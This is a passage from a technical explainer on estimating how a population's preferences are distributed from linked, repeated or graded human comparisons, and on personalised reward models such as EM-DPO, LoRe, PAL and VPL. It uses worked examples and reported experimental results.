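Ge and colleagues prove nearly all their results about linked comparisons using the linear model introduced earlier, in which a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's D features and each person's vector of weights has length one. They describe the population by the moments of these vectors, which are averages of products of weights.

The first moment is the average weight on each feature. The second consists of the average square of each weight and the average product of each pair of weights, so it shows how much people differ and whether those who value one feature also tend to value another. Third moments can show whether a small group lies far to one side of the average. Fourth moments help to distinguish a few extreme people from many moderately unusual ones. The number of entries grows quickly from one moment to the next. With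 ten features, the fourth moment has 10,000 entries, of which 715 are distinct.

The second moment of the weights distinguishes camps that disagree about secularity from camps that disagree about practicality, which single comparisons could not do. The average squared weight on the secular feature is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Asking each person two questions is enough to tell whether the camps disagree about secularity or practicality. Suppose response X is more secular than Y in both pairs, but slightly more practical in one and slightly less practical in the other. If the camps disagree about secularity, each person chooses X both times or not at all. If they disagree about practicality, each person chooses X exactly once. X wins 50% of the comparisons in each pair either way, so one comparison per person would not distinguish the two cases.

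A developer who doesn't know in advance what people disagree about can ask random questions. For each person, the developer draws two directions, q₁ and q₂, independently and with all directions equally likely. If the person answers "yes" to both, the developer multiplies every entry of q₁ by every entry of q₂ and records the resulting table. The estimate of the second moment is

(sum of these tables over everyone who answers "yes" twice) / (c² × n)

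where c is the same constant as in the estimator for one comparison. As before, the questions to which a person with vector v answers "yes" average out to c × v. The second question is independent of the first, so the average of the products is the product of the averages. This is c² times the table of products of the person's own weights, and averaging over people gives the second moment.

Using the same answer twice would not work. A person who says "yes" to q would say "no" to −q, but multiplying the entries of q by each other gives the same table as multiplying the entries of −q by each other. The average table would therefore be the same whatever a person prefers.

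The method extends to any number of questions, so k comparisons per person identify the first k moments. Ge and colleagues show that for every k, some pair of populations has the same first k moments but a different moment of order k + 1, which suggests that k comparisons may also be necessary to identify the first k moments.

### Why two comparisons can identify everything

Two comparisons per person are enough to identify every moment of the distribution of weight vectors, and therefore the distribution itself. The case of two features shows why. A person's vector is a direction on a circle, at some angle φ, and a question is another direction, at a random angle θ. The person answers "yes" if the two directions are within 90 degrees of each other.

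Any distribution of people around the circle has a description in terms of waves, namely the population averages of cos φ, cos 2φ, cos 3φ and so on, together with the matching sines. To see which of these a single answer can reveal, score each "yes" as cos(jθ) and each "no" as zero. Over all possible questions, a person's average score is

cos(jφ) × sin(j × 90°) / (jπ)

For odd j, the sine is 1 or −1, so the developer can divide by the known factors and recover cos(jφ) from single answers. For even j, the sine is zero, so single answers give no information about that wave. This also keeps opposite camps hidden, because reversing someone's vector changes the sign of every odd wave but leaves every even wave unchanged.

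A product of two odd waves supplies the missing even ones. For example,

cos 2φ = 2 × cos φ × cos φ − 1

cos 4φ = 2 × cos φ × cos 3φ − cos 2φ

One answer from a person gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of cos φ for that person, and a second, independent answer gives one of cos 3φ. The product of the two estimates is an unbiased estimate of cos φ cos 3φ, so averaging it over many people recovers the even wave. The developer needs only two answers per person, because products of two odd waves give all the even ones.

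In higher dimensions, Ge and colleagues make the same argument with spherical harmonics, the counterparts of these waves on a sphere. One answer per person determines all odd moments, and products of two answers from the same person determine all even ones. Because every vector has length one, the moments together determine the distribution.

They state that the results for several comparisons extend to people who make Bradley–Terry errors. This requires the errors in a person's two answers to be independent once their preferences are fixed. If an annotator always clicks on the left-hand response, the two answers will agree more often than the annotator's preferences imply, and the developer could mistake a habit for a strong opinion. Randomising which response appears on the left would remove this particular problem.

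### How many people this takes

Estimating high moments from two answers is possible but may require a very large number of people. In the example with two features, the developer scores a "yes" as −3π cos 3θ to estimate cos 3φ. A single score can be as large as 9.4, although the true value is never above 1, so it takes many people to average out the noise. The number needed grows with more features and higher moments.

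Ge and colleagues prove upper bounds on the number of people needed to estimate the jth moment. If each person makes j comparisons, the bound grows in proportion to D^⌈j/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If each person makes only two, it grows roughly as D^(3j+2). Here is what this means for the fourth moment with ten features:

| | Four comparisons per person | Two comparisons per person |
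|---|---|---|
| Growth with D | D² | D¹⁴ |
| Value at D = 10 | 100 | 100 trillion |
| People who are enough for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence | about 210 million | about 10¹⁹ |

The last row includes the constants from the proofs and assumes that people make no errors. An upper bound gives a number of people that is certainly enough, but fewer might also be enough. Even the smaller figure far exceeds the number of people in any existing dataset, and the larger one is more than a billion times the world's population.

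The two-comparison bound is certainly too high for the second moment. Both theorems apply to that moment when people make two comparisons, but from the same data, the two-comparison theorem has the required number of people growing as D⁸, and the other theorem only as D. At D = 10, D⁸ is 100 million, while D is 10. Ge and colleagues don't prove that estimating higher moments from two comparisons must take so many people, so a better method might need far fewer.

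Their sharper bound for the second moment, again with ten features, shows that about 430,000 people making two comparisons each are enough to guarantee that the estimated average squared utility is within 0.1 of the true value for any response whose feature vector has length one. This is still coarse, because the average squared utility would itself be only 0.1 if people's vectors pointed evenly in all directions. An error of 0.1 is small enough to detect a strong split along one direction, but mapping mild differences would require a much smaller error and therefore many more people.

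Careless answers raise the bounds further, especially for higher moments, because the estimator divides by a higher power of c. With ten features and β = 5, c falls to about 69% of its error-free value. This multiplies the bound for the second moment by about 4.5 and the bound for the fourth moment, which uses four comparisons per annotator, by about 20.

### Collective targets that use higher moments

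Collective targets other than average utility require more than the average vector.

| Target | Moments needed |
|---|---|
| Average utility | First |
| Average utility minus α times the standard deviation | First and second |
| Nash welfare | Several, for an approximation |
| Best set of responses | Possibly hundreds, for a guaranteed approximation |

The first two moments give the mean and standard deviation of utility for any response, so a developer can penalise responses that divide people. The guarantee is weaker than the one for average utility because taking a square root can magnify small errors. With α = 1 and a response of length one, an error of ε in the moments can change the risk-adjusted welfare by up to 3.5 × √ε. Keeping that change below 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.0008, and reaching it takes roughly 14,000 times as many people as reaching ε = 0.1.

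This worst case arises when people almost agree and the standard deviation is close to zero. If the true standard deviation is about 0.5, an ε of 0.025 is enough, which takes only about 16 times as many people. The developer can therefore measure large disagreements, which matter most here, with far fewer people than in the worst case.

Nash welfare averages the logarithm of utility, which no finite number of moments determines exactly. Ge and colleagues therefore approximate the logarithm with a polynomial, whose average can be calculated from the moments. The approximation is less accurate when people's utilities for the response differ more widely. If the highest utility is at most four times the lowest, two moments bring the error below 0.04. If it can be 100 times the lowest, the error may still be 0.11 with ten moments.

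Nash welfare also requires every utility to be positive. In the linear model, two people with opposite vectors always have opposite utilities for a response, so Nash welfare is undefined for a population with opposed camps unless the developer adds a constant to everyone's utility. The size of this constant affects how much weight the least satisfied people get, and comparisons don't determine it.

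It is harder still to choose a set of responses by its top-choice welfare, which is the average utility people get from their favourite response in the set. Ge and colleagues prove that a developer who knows on the order of D/ε moments can come within ε of the best set. For ten features, ε = 0.1 and utilities of at most 1, their formula gives 200 moments, though they do not claim that this many are necessary.

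When the set contains only two responses, the first two moments of people's utilities bound its top-choice welfare. This welfare equals the mean of the two responses' average utilities plus half the average absolute gap between each person's utilities for them. The second moment gives the average squared gap. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the average absolute gap is at least the average squared gap and at most its square root.

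In the earlier example of 100 people and three responses to a user's loss, this puts the top-choice welfare of the secular and faith-based pair between 0.74 and 0.86. The actual value is 0.82. The secular and balanced pair can reach at most 0.64, so the developer can rule it out. The range for the balanced and faith-based pair, 0.66 to 0.78, overlaps with the first pair's range, so these bounds alone don't show which of the two is better.

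### Choosing the best of three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis recommend in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that each person choose the best of three responses instead of making a second comparison. They too assume linear utilities, and they restate an economics theorem published by Fox and colleagues in 2012, under which one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weight vectors.

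Suppose again that people fall into two opposed camps, and that response X is secular while Y and Z are neutral. Half of the people value X at 0.4 more than Y and Z, half value it at 0.4 less, and β is 5. When people compare X with Y alone, X wins 50% of the time. When they choose among all three, those who like X pick it 79% of the time and those who dislike it pick it 6% of the time, so X gets 43% of the choices overall. If nobody cared about secularity, X would get 33%.

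The difference arises because two equally good responses are each chosen 50% of the time, so people who like a response can raise its share as much as people who dislike it can lower it. With three equally good responses, each is chosen 33% of the time, so opposite preferences no longer cancel, because a response's share can rise by more than it can fall.

The proof of the paper's negative result for binary comparisons covers only one comparison per person, but the abstract extends the result to any finite amount of data per person. That broader claim seems to contradict the result for two comparisons. The proof's example is a population split into two groups with opposed preferences, and two answers linked to the same person would reveal the split.

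The positive results fit together well. If people make no errors, choosing X from X, Y and Z shows that the person prefers X to Y and also X to Z. One choice among three therefore contains two linked comparisons. Showing a third response is one way to collect them, and asking a second question is another. The theorems still rest on different assumptions:

| | Two comparisons | One choice among three |
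|---|---|---|
| Answers that need linking | Two | None |
| Weight vectors | All have the same length | Lengths may vary, within limits on extreme values |
| Errors | None in the main proof, with an extension to Bradley–Terry errors | The version of Bradley–Terry for three or more options |
| Responses | Can differ in any direction | Features vary freely within a region around zero |

The second theorem has the advantage of allowing vectors to vary in length. A longer vector means that a person's choices follow their utilities more reliably, so the theorem covers differences in consistency as well as in taste, provided that errors have exactly the assumed form. Both results also require that the questions people receive are unrelated to their preferences.

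Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, who chose between short phrases describing character traits. Two of the personalities were exact opposites and made up 30% of users each, and the other 40% had the third. Each user made one choice, either between two phrases or among three. Chidambaram and colleagues then used a method that infers hidden user types and trains a separate language model for each. The table shows how often the best of these models matched each personality's preferences.

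| | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| True types known, with more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |
| Types inferred from choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Types inferred from choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |

Choices among three options modestly improved the results for both opposed personalities, as the theorem would suggest, but accuracy for the third personality fell slightly. Models trained with inferred types still performed much worse than those trained with the true types. Part of the improvement may come from the extra information in each answer, because the experiment held the number of answers fixed rather than the number of comparisons they contain. The experiment supports the proposal but doesn't show that developers could recover real people's types this way.

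Two comparisons, or one choice among three, are not enough to show what a particular person wants. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, a developer can identify an individual's weights from binary choices if the developer knows how likely the person is to choose each response in enough different pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns these probabilities into equations that determine the weights. This takes at least D pairs, or 4,096 for a reward model built on LLaMA 7B, and knowing the probabilities exactly would require many answers to each pair. Describing a population is much easier because different people can answer different questions.

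Some datasets already link comparisons from the same person, such as the first choices in Community Alignment and the rankings in InstructGPT, but a developer who splits these records into anonymous pairs loses the links. Chatbot Arena could link some votes through IP addresses, but its visitors write their own prompts, so the questions they answer depend on what they care about. People who return to vote may also differ from those who vote once. Linking their votes would therefore not satisfy the theorems' assumptions. A developer could come much closer by assigning two random questions to each paid annotator.

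## Measuring strength of preference with repeated or graded answers

Answers to different questions can show how strongly someone feels if the same known features drive all their preferences. A developer who doesn't want to assume this could ask the same person the same question more than once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weaker someone's preference is, the more often they contradict themselves. The developer could also ask people how much better their chosen response is.

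### Asking the same question twice

At β = 5, A wins 55% of comparisons in each of the three populations introduced earlier. If everyone answers twice and their errors are independent, the populations can be told apart.

| Population | A both times | One of each | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.04 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 75% prefer A by 0.2, 25% prefer B by 1.0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
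| 55% prefer A by 1.0, 45% prefer B by 1.0 | 54% | 1% | 44% |

In the 75/25 population, someone in the majority picks A with probability 0.731, and so picks it twice with probability 0.534. The majority adds 0.75 × 0.534 = 0.40 to the share of people who pick A both times, and the minority adds almost nothing. If everyone prefers A by 0.04, that share is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30. Asking about 100 people twice is enough to tell the two populations apart with few mistakes.

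This only works if the developer already knows that the population is one of the three. Suppose a third of people prefer A by 1.0 and two thirds prefer B by 0.143. This population gives A twice 40% of the time, B twice 30% of the time and one of each 30% of the time, just like the 75/25 population. But its average utility is 0.24 higher for A, while the 75/25 population's is 0.10 higher for B. Two answers per person therefore don't show which response is better on average, however many people answer.

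A third answer separates these two populations, because A wins all three times for 35% of people in one and 29% in the other. But then another pair of populations will agree on three answers. Someone who chooses A with probability p will choose it w times and B k − w times, in a given order, with probability

p^w × (1 − p)^(k − w)

If each person answers the same comparison k times, the distribution of answers across the population depends only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k, where p is a person's probability of choosing a given option. These averages are the first k moments of people's choice probabilities. Average utility depends on the average of log(p / (1 − p)), which is not a polynomial in p, so a finite number of moments generally does not determine it.

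For any k, Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that have the same first k moments but favour opposite responses. The difference hidden this way is at least as large as the error of the best degree-k polynomial approximation to people's utility gaps. This error shrinks exponentially as k grows, so to rank responses whose average utilities differ by Δ, a developer needs a number of repetitions at least proportional to log(1/Δ). By their formula, at β = 5 one population can favour A by 0.01 and another can favour B by 0.01 while both give identical answers, even if everyone answers eight times.

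### Turning repeated answers into average utility

An obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap from their own answers and then average the estimates. If A wins W of a person's k comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an estimated gap of

(1/β) × log(W / (k − W))

This is infinite if the person always gives the same answer. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the developer can cap the estimates at 1 and −1.

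The cap biases estimates of strong preferences. If someone's true gap is 1, chance can push their estimate down but not up, so on average it falls short by an amount proportional to 1/√k. The bias for people with moderate preferences is much smaller, proportional to 1/k. Aiyer and Shao consider a population in which slightly more than a third of people prefer A by 1 and the rest prefer B by 0.5. A is slightly better on average, but underestimating its supporters' preferences can hide this. To prevent that, the shortfall must be smaller than Δ, which takes a number of repetitions proportional to 1/Δ². Asking more people reduces the random error in the average but not the bias.

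Their correction replaces the logarithm with harmonic numbers, where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m and H(0) = 0. The estimate for each person becomes

(1/β) × (H(W) − H(k − W))

If A wins three of four comparisons, the term in brackets is 0.83 instead of log 3 = 1.10. If A wins all four, it is 2.08 instead of infinity. The correction works because a person's true utility gap equals an infinite sum:

(1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …], where q = 1 − p

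The expected value of the harmonic estimate equals the first k terms of this sum. The estimate's bias is the remainder, which shrinks exponentially as k grows, so the developer needs on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions. Aiyer and Shao reach the same order by keeping the capped estimates and converting each one to a less biased value with a lookup table.

For the 75/25 population at β = 5, both estimates should approach the true gap of −0.10. With unlimited people, their expected values are:

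| Repetitions | Capped average | Harmonic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.100 | +0.020 |
| 2 | +0.100 | +0.030 |
| 5 | −0.002 | +0.027 |
| 12 | −0.066 | −0.002 |
| 50 | −0.079 | −0.059 |

The harmonic estimate first favours B at 12 repetitions, whereas the capped average does so at five. The cap happens to suit this population, because someone who chooses B five times out of five gets a capped estimate of −1, which is correct for the minority, but a harmonic estimate of only −0.46. In other populations, the harmonic estimate needs fewer repetitions. If 34% prefer A by 1 and 66% prefer B by 0.5, A is better on average by 0.01. The harmonic estimate favours A after about 190 repetitions, but the capped average still favours B after 500.

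No annotator will answer the same question 190 times. The number is so large because the remainder shrinks roughly in proportion to σ(β)^k, and σ(5) is 0.993. For a gap of 0.1, the formula in Aiyer and Shao's proof gives 21 repetitions at β = 1 but about 1,260 at β = 5. Their results establish how the number grows as Δ shrinks with β held fixed, but bound the number itself only loosely. For a gap of 0.01 at β = 5, the proofs place it between nine and about 1,600.

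### Stopping at random

Few people need to answer many times if the developer randomly decides when to stop asking. Aiyer and Shao adapt a method called Russian roulette, which physicists developed to estimate infinite sums with finite computation. Their version uses the same sum as the harmonic estimate, where p^j is the probability that A wins j times in a row and q^j is the probability that B does.

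At β = 1, their version works as follows:

1. Everyone answers once. A win for A scores +1, and a win for B scores −1.
2. A random 43% of people answer a second time. If their answer is the same, the score moves another 1.16 in the same direction.
3. About 25% of all people answer a third time. If all three answers are the same, the score moves another 1.33, and so on up to a fixed maximum.

The larger steps make up for the people who stopped earlier, so the average score has the same expected value as the harmonic estimate with that maximum. The actual algorithm also averages over the orders in which the answers could have come, to reduce noise. At β = 1, the average number of answers per person stays below 2.4, however high the maximum is. At β = 5, the same settings would give an average of up to 5.7.

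The developer has to choose the maximum number of times to ask someone the same question, based on the smallest gap that matters. Aiyer and Shao also describe a version with no maximum, but it could in principle repeat a question any number of times.

### Results on simulated answers

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on simulated users who compared five language models, with β = 1. They designed this population so that strong and moderate preferences affect the ranking in opposite ways. The table gives the smallest number of repetitions, among those they tried, that ranked all five models correctly given unlimited users.

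| Smallest gap in average utility | Capped average | Harmonic estimate | Russian roulette, average (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 (1) |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.84 (4) |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.14 (8) |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.24 (12) |

The corrected methods need far fewer repetitions when gaps are small, but for gaps of 0.02 or more, a single comparison was enough even in this unfavourable population. Win rates and average utility rarely disagree at β = 1.

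In another test, they grouped the prompts from an Arena dataset into 30 clusters and used the votes to estimate how well each of five models does in each cluster. They then adjusted the utilities so that the models' averages were 0.005 apart. When the clusters were as common as in the real data, one comparison again gave the right ranking. Repetition was needed only when they reweighted the clusters to mislead the capped average. The capped average then needed 96 repetitions, while the harmonic estimate needed four. This is mild evidence that the worst cases are rare, although the chosen value of β favours that conclusion.

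Repetition also doesn't reduce the number of people required, which still grows in proportion to 1/Δ². In the reweighted Arena population, with up to 32 repetitions, the harmonic estimate ranked the models correctly in 60% of runs with 100,000 sampled users and in nearly all runs with a million. The Russian roulette estimate ranked them correctly in 9% and 64% of runs, respectively. It was noisier per person but used only about 2.3 comparisons from each, instead of 32. With a million users, it did about as well as the harmonic estimate did with 100,000, and used fewer comparisons in total.

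### When people remember their answers

All these methods treat a person's answers as independent, like repeated tosses of the same biased coin. But someone who sees the same two responses a minute later may remember what they chose. If everyone in the 75/25 population repeated their first answer 12 times, 55% would always choose A and 45% would always choose B. The harmonic estimate would then favour A by 0.06, because 12 copies of an answer contain no more information than one. With 12 repetitions, the estimate is otherwise so close to zero that it would favour A even if only 3% of people repeated their first answer.

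Inconsistent answers can reflect a weak preference, but they can also come from carelessness. A careless annotator with β = 1 who prefers A by 1.0 chooses it 73% of the time, and so does a careful annotator with β = 5 who prefers it by 0.2. Repeating this question won't distinguish them, however many times they answer it. Aiyer and Shao avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has the same known β. If β varies, their method gives less weight to careless people, much as it would to people with weak preferences.

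*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information, provides some evidence on how consistent people are. Its 87 participants judged pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used details about the participant. They could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

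| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Total | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern if "much better" reflects a larger utility gap. But the difference of 15 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points if we treat all 75 judgments as independent, and the real uncertainty is larger because the judgments came from only ten people.

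If all the inconsistency came from Bradley–Terry errors, these rates would imply that people choose their preferred answer about 85% of the time when they call it much better and 71% of the time when they call it slightly better. The utility gap would then be about twice as large for "much better" as for "slightly better", or about 0.34 and 0.18 at β = 5. If "much better" instead meant a gap close to the maximum of 1, β would be only about 1.7. The unavoidable distortion from asking each person once would then be 1.23 instead of 2.53, so repetition would have much less distortion to reduce. This calculation probably understates how reliably people choose, since a switch to "about the same" also counts as a change.

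People's opinions can also change in three days, and under the Bradley–Terry model such a change would look like a weak preference. A shorter delay would reduce this problem but make it easier for annotators to remember their first answer. The study did not vary the delay, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from memory.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, and the paper reports that their answers were highly stable. Preference depends more on taste than similarity does, so the same people might be less consistent when choosing the response they prefer.

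A developer could reduce the effect of memory by repeating a comparison with different text. If utility is a weighted sum of known features, pairs of responses that differ by the same amounts in those features are equivalent comparisons, so an annotator could make the same comparison several times without seeing the same text twice. However, this relies on the linear assumption that repetition was supposed to avoid, and it fails if the annotator's preferences depend on the topic.

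### Asking people how strongly they feel

Asking for a graded answer takes less of an annotator's time than asking the same question repeatedly. Ge and colleagues note that many preference datasets already include graded answers, and that people find it easier to call a preference strong or weak than to put a number on it. They model a graded question as asking whether someone prefers X to Y by at least a threshold t that is the same for everyone.

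In the linear model, one graded answer per person is enough to identify the entire distribution of preferences for almost every threshold. For example, two opposed camps might compare responses X and Y, where X is more secular but otherwise identical. Half the people say that X is much better if the camps disagree about secularity, but nobody says so if they disagree about practicality. In an ordinary comparison, X has a win rate of 50% in both cases.

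The earlier example with two features shows why the threshold matters. There, a person whose preferences point in direction φ says "yes" to an ordinary question in direction θ if the two are within 90 degrees of each other. For a graded question the limit is a smaller angle a, whose cosine is t. If the developer again scores each "yes" as cos(jθ), the person's average score over all questions is

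cos(jφ) × sin(j × a) / (jπ)

At 90 degrees, the sine is zero for every even j, which is why ordinary comparisons miss half of the waves that describe the population. A threshold of 0.6 gives an angle of about 53.13 degrees, where the sine is never zero. A threshold of 0.5 gives exactly 60 degrees, where the sine is zero for every third j, so every third wave is missed. Ge and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of features. Some thresholds leave certain moments undetermined, but a randomly chosen threshold will almost certainly not be one of them. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is enough to determine the first two moments.

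The proof doesn't establish how many people the developer would need. The estimate divides by the sine, which can be close to zero without reaching it. At a threshold of 0.6, for example, the sine for the 17th wave has an absolute value of 0.056. Dividing by it makes the noise about 18 times as large as it would be if the sine were 1, so the developer would need about 320 times as many people for the same precision. Ge and colleagues leave the sample size to future work because they have no general bound on how close a given threshold is to one of these blind spots.

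Graded questions also require more control over the responses than ordinary comparisons. When annotators make no errors, their answer to an ordinary comparison depends only on the direction of the difference between the two responses. Their answer to a graded question also depends on the size of the difference, because people are more likely to call a preference strong when the responses differ more. The developer therefore has to find pairs that differ by the same amount in every direction.

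### What "much better" is worth

Without the linear model, a developer has to decide how many slight preferences one strong preference outweighs. Suppose people in the 75/25 population make no errors and use "much better" for any gap above 0.5. Then 75% say A is slightly better, and 25% say B is much better. If "slightly" counts as 1 and "much" as 2, A wins 75 points to 50. If "much" counts as 5, B wins 125 points to 75. The two responses tie if "much" counts as 3.

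If 75% of annotators slightly prefer A and 25% strongly prefer B, the labels alone don't determine which has the higher average utility. A slight preference could be a utility difference of anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and a strong one from 0.5 to 1, so the difference in average utility could be up to 0.25 in either direction. The range would be wider without grades. If the developer knew only that 75% preferred A, the difference could be anywhere from 0.25 in favour of B to 0.75 in favour of A.

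People also use scales differently. One annotator might call any noticeable improvement "much better", while another might use the phrase only when the other answer is wrong or offensive. If the 75 people in the majority graded like the first annotator and the 25 in the minority like the second, the grades would make the majority's preference look stronger than the minority's. Finer scales don't remove this problem. On PRISM's scale from 1 to 100, one person may give an answer 80 while another who likes it just as much gives it 60.

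With enough answers from each person, a developer could partly correct for differences in how readily people call a preference strong. If everyone's weight vector has length one, as Ge and colleagues assume, people with the same threshold should report strong preferences on the same share of random questions. Someone who reports them twice as often as others probably has a lower threshold. But this correction would also erase real differences in how much people care overall.

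Developers sometimes use grades to select data rather than to measure utility. Because slight preferences were inconsistent in the repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its preference model only on the "much better" judgments, which were 291 of the 821 usable ones. This filter can change whose preferences count. In the 75/25 population, it would leave only the minority's answers, and B would win. B also has the higher average utility in that population, but the filter would still choose B if 90% preferred A by 0.2 and 10% preferred B by 0.6, even though A would then be better on average by 0.12.

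Keeping the slight preferences but giving them less weight would avoid this. Repeated answers could help set the weights, because under the Bradley–Terry model their consistency shows how large a typical slight or strong preference is. The repeat test suggests that strong preferences are about twice as large as slight ones, though it included only ten people. A developer who applied that ratio to the 75/25 population would still wrongly choose A, because the strong preferences there are five times as large as the slight ones. Even a good estimate of what "much better" usually means can therefore give the wrong answer for a particular pair of responses.

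## Estimating individual preferences by borrowing from other annotators

Developers rarely have enough comparisons from one person to estimate that person's preferences. Film and shopping sites have a similar problem. They assume that tastes follow a limited number of patterns and learn those patterns from all their customers' choices. They then need only a few choices from a new customer to estimate which patterns fit.

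Several methods apply this idea to language models. Some group people into types, some describe each person as a mixture of shared components, and some use a neural network to turn a person's answers into a code. They all require data that identifies which answers came from the same person.

### Hidden types

Suppose that everyone belongs to one of a few types, and that people of the same type have the same utilities. Nobody knows what the types want or who belongs to which. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* tackles this with EM-DPO, which combines DPO with a standard statistical method called expectation–maximisation. Its inputs are comparisons grouped by annotator and a guess at the number of types. The algorithm keeps one copy of the language model for each type and alternates between two steps:

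1. For each annotator, it calculates the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's share of the population, multiplied by the probability that the type's model gives to all of the person's answers.
2. It sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities. It then trains each copy on everyone's comparisons, weighting a person's answers by the probability that they belong to that type.

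A simpler clustering method supplies the first guess at who belongs together, and a bad first guess can lead to a bad final result.

The developer can apply the first step to a new person's answers without further training. Suppose one type makes up 75% of people and chooses secular responses 80% of the time, while the other type chooses them 20% of the time. Someone who chooses a religious response once has a 57% probability of belonging to the smaller type. If they choose religious responses three times out of three, the probability is 96%. The method therefore has no fixed minimum number of answers.

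Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO only on simulated people. In one experiment, they used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 users who answered 32 questions each. For each country, they then measured how often the best of the resulting models predicted that country's users' choices.

| | Britain (15% of users) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
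|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Separate models, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO helped the British and Pakistani users but did slightly worse than a single model for the other two countries. There was little to gain, because even models trained with each user's country given were only about one point better than the single model on average. EM-DPO also gave chosen responses a larger lead over rejected ones, but that can simply mean the model is more confident.

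More types can describe people more accurately but leave fewer comparisons for each type. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) analyses this trade-off for a version that assigns each person to exactly one cluster.

### Shared components with personal weights

Many people don't fit a type, since they may share one taste with some people and another with others. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each response several scores. A person's utility for the response is a weighted average of these scores, with personal weights that are never negative and add up to 1. One score might be higher for practical advice and another for brevity, but training finds the scores without labels for what they measure, so they need not have a simple meaning.

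The method takes comparisons grouped by annotator and, for each response, a vector of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model. In the version that Bose and colleagues tested, each component is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training fits the components and everyone's personal weights together by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which is averaged within each person first so that annotators who answered more questions don't count for more. For a new person, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only the personal weights. With five components, the developer estimates only four numbers, because the fifth weight follows from the others.

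PAL (Chen et al., 2024) places people and responses in the same space. Each person has an ideal point, a personal mixture of a few shared prototype points, and prefers responses closer to it. For a new person, PAL again needs to estimate only the mixture weights. Another version of PAL is mathematically a special case of LoRe.

Park and colleagues study the same structure, with a shared representation and personal weights, and bound its error. Everyone's comparisons help estimate the representation, so the error from that step shrinks as the total number of comparisons, N, grows. Another part of the error is roughly proportional to the number of components divided by k, the number of comparisons per person, so recruiting more people doesn't reduce it. The bound also requires people's weights to vary in every direction, since nobody can learn how a component affects choices if no annotator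 cares about it.

### Codes inferred by a network

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues also published in 2024, uses a neural network in place of the fitted weights. This network, called an encoder, takes all of a person's comparisons and outputs a list of numbers called a code. A second network takes the code and a response and outputs that person's score for the response.

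Training adjusts both networks together so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. It also adds random noise to the codes, which helps the second network give sensible scores for codes between those of the training annotators. For a new person, the developer runs the encoder on whatever answers are available, without further training.

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe, PAL and VPL on real annotators. From PRISM they took 643 people for training and 643 new people, with fewer than four comparisons each on average. They also used judgments of Reddit summaries by 40 paid workers. Half of the workers supplied 100 or 150 training comparisons each, and the other half, treated as new people, supplied 50 each. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted held-out choices.

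| | PRISM, training annotators | PRISM, new people | Summaries, new people (100 per training annotator) | Summaries, new people (150 per training annotator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 62.7% |

On PRISM, LoRe beat the pooled model by ten points for new people. PAL matched LoRe on the people it had trained on, but both PAL and VPL did worse than the pooled model for new people.

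Part of LoRe's lead probably doesn't come from modeling personal taste. On the summaries, the lead fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the training annotators supplied more comparisons, because the pooled model improved a lot and LoRe hardly did. Differences in taste don't shrink when a dataset grows, so LoRe seems to have been better at learning from little data. A version of LoRe with the same weights for everyone would show how much the personal weights contribute, but the baselines didn't include one.

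They do seem to contribute something, since LoRe's accuracy kept rising as new people answered more questions, while PAL and VPL barely improved. Bose and colleagues tested PAL and VPL on the same fixed vectors that LoRe used, and both methods might do better in other set-ups.

In a simulation of users with very different tastes, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new users' choices from nine answers each, compared with 86.4% for the pooled model. But these users' utilities were mixtures of ten existing reward models, so the simulation built in the structure that LoRe assumes.

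### When the shared pattern can't be learned

All these methods assume that a few answers from each of many people can be combined into a good estimate of what those people have in common. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail completely. In its model, as in PAL, each person has an ideal point, but everyone measures distance with the same metric, which determines how much a difference in one feature counts relative to differences in others.

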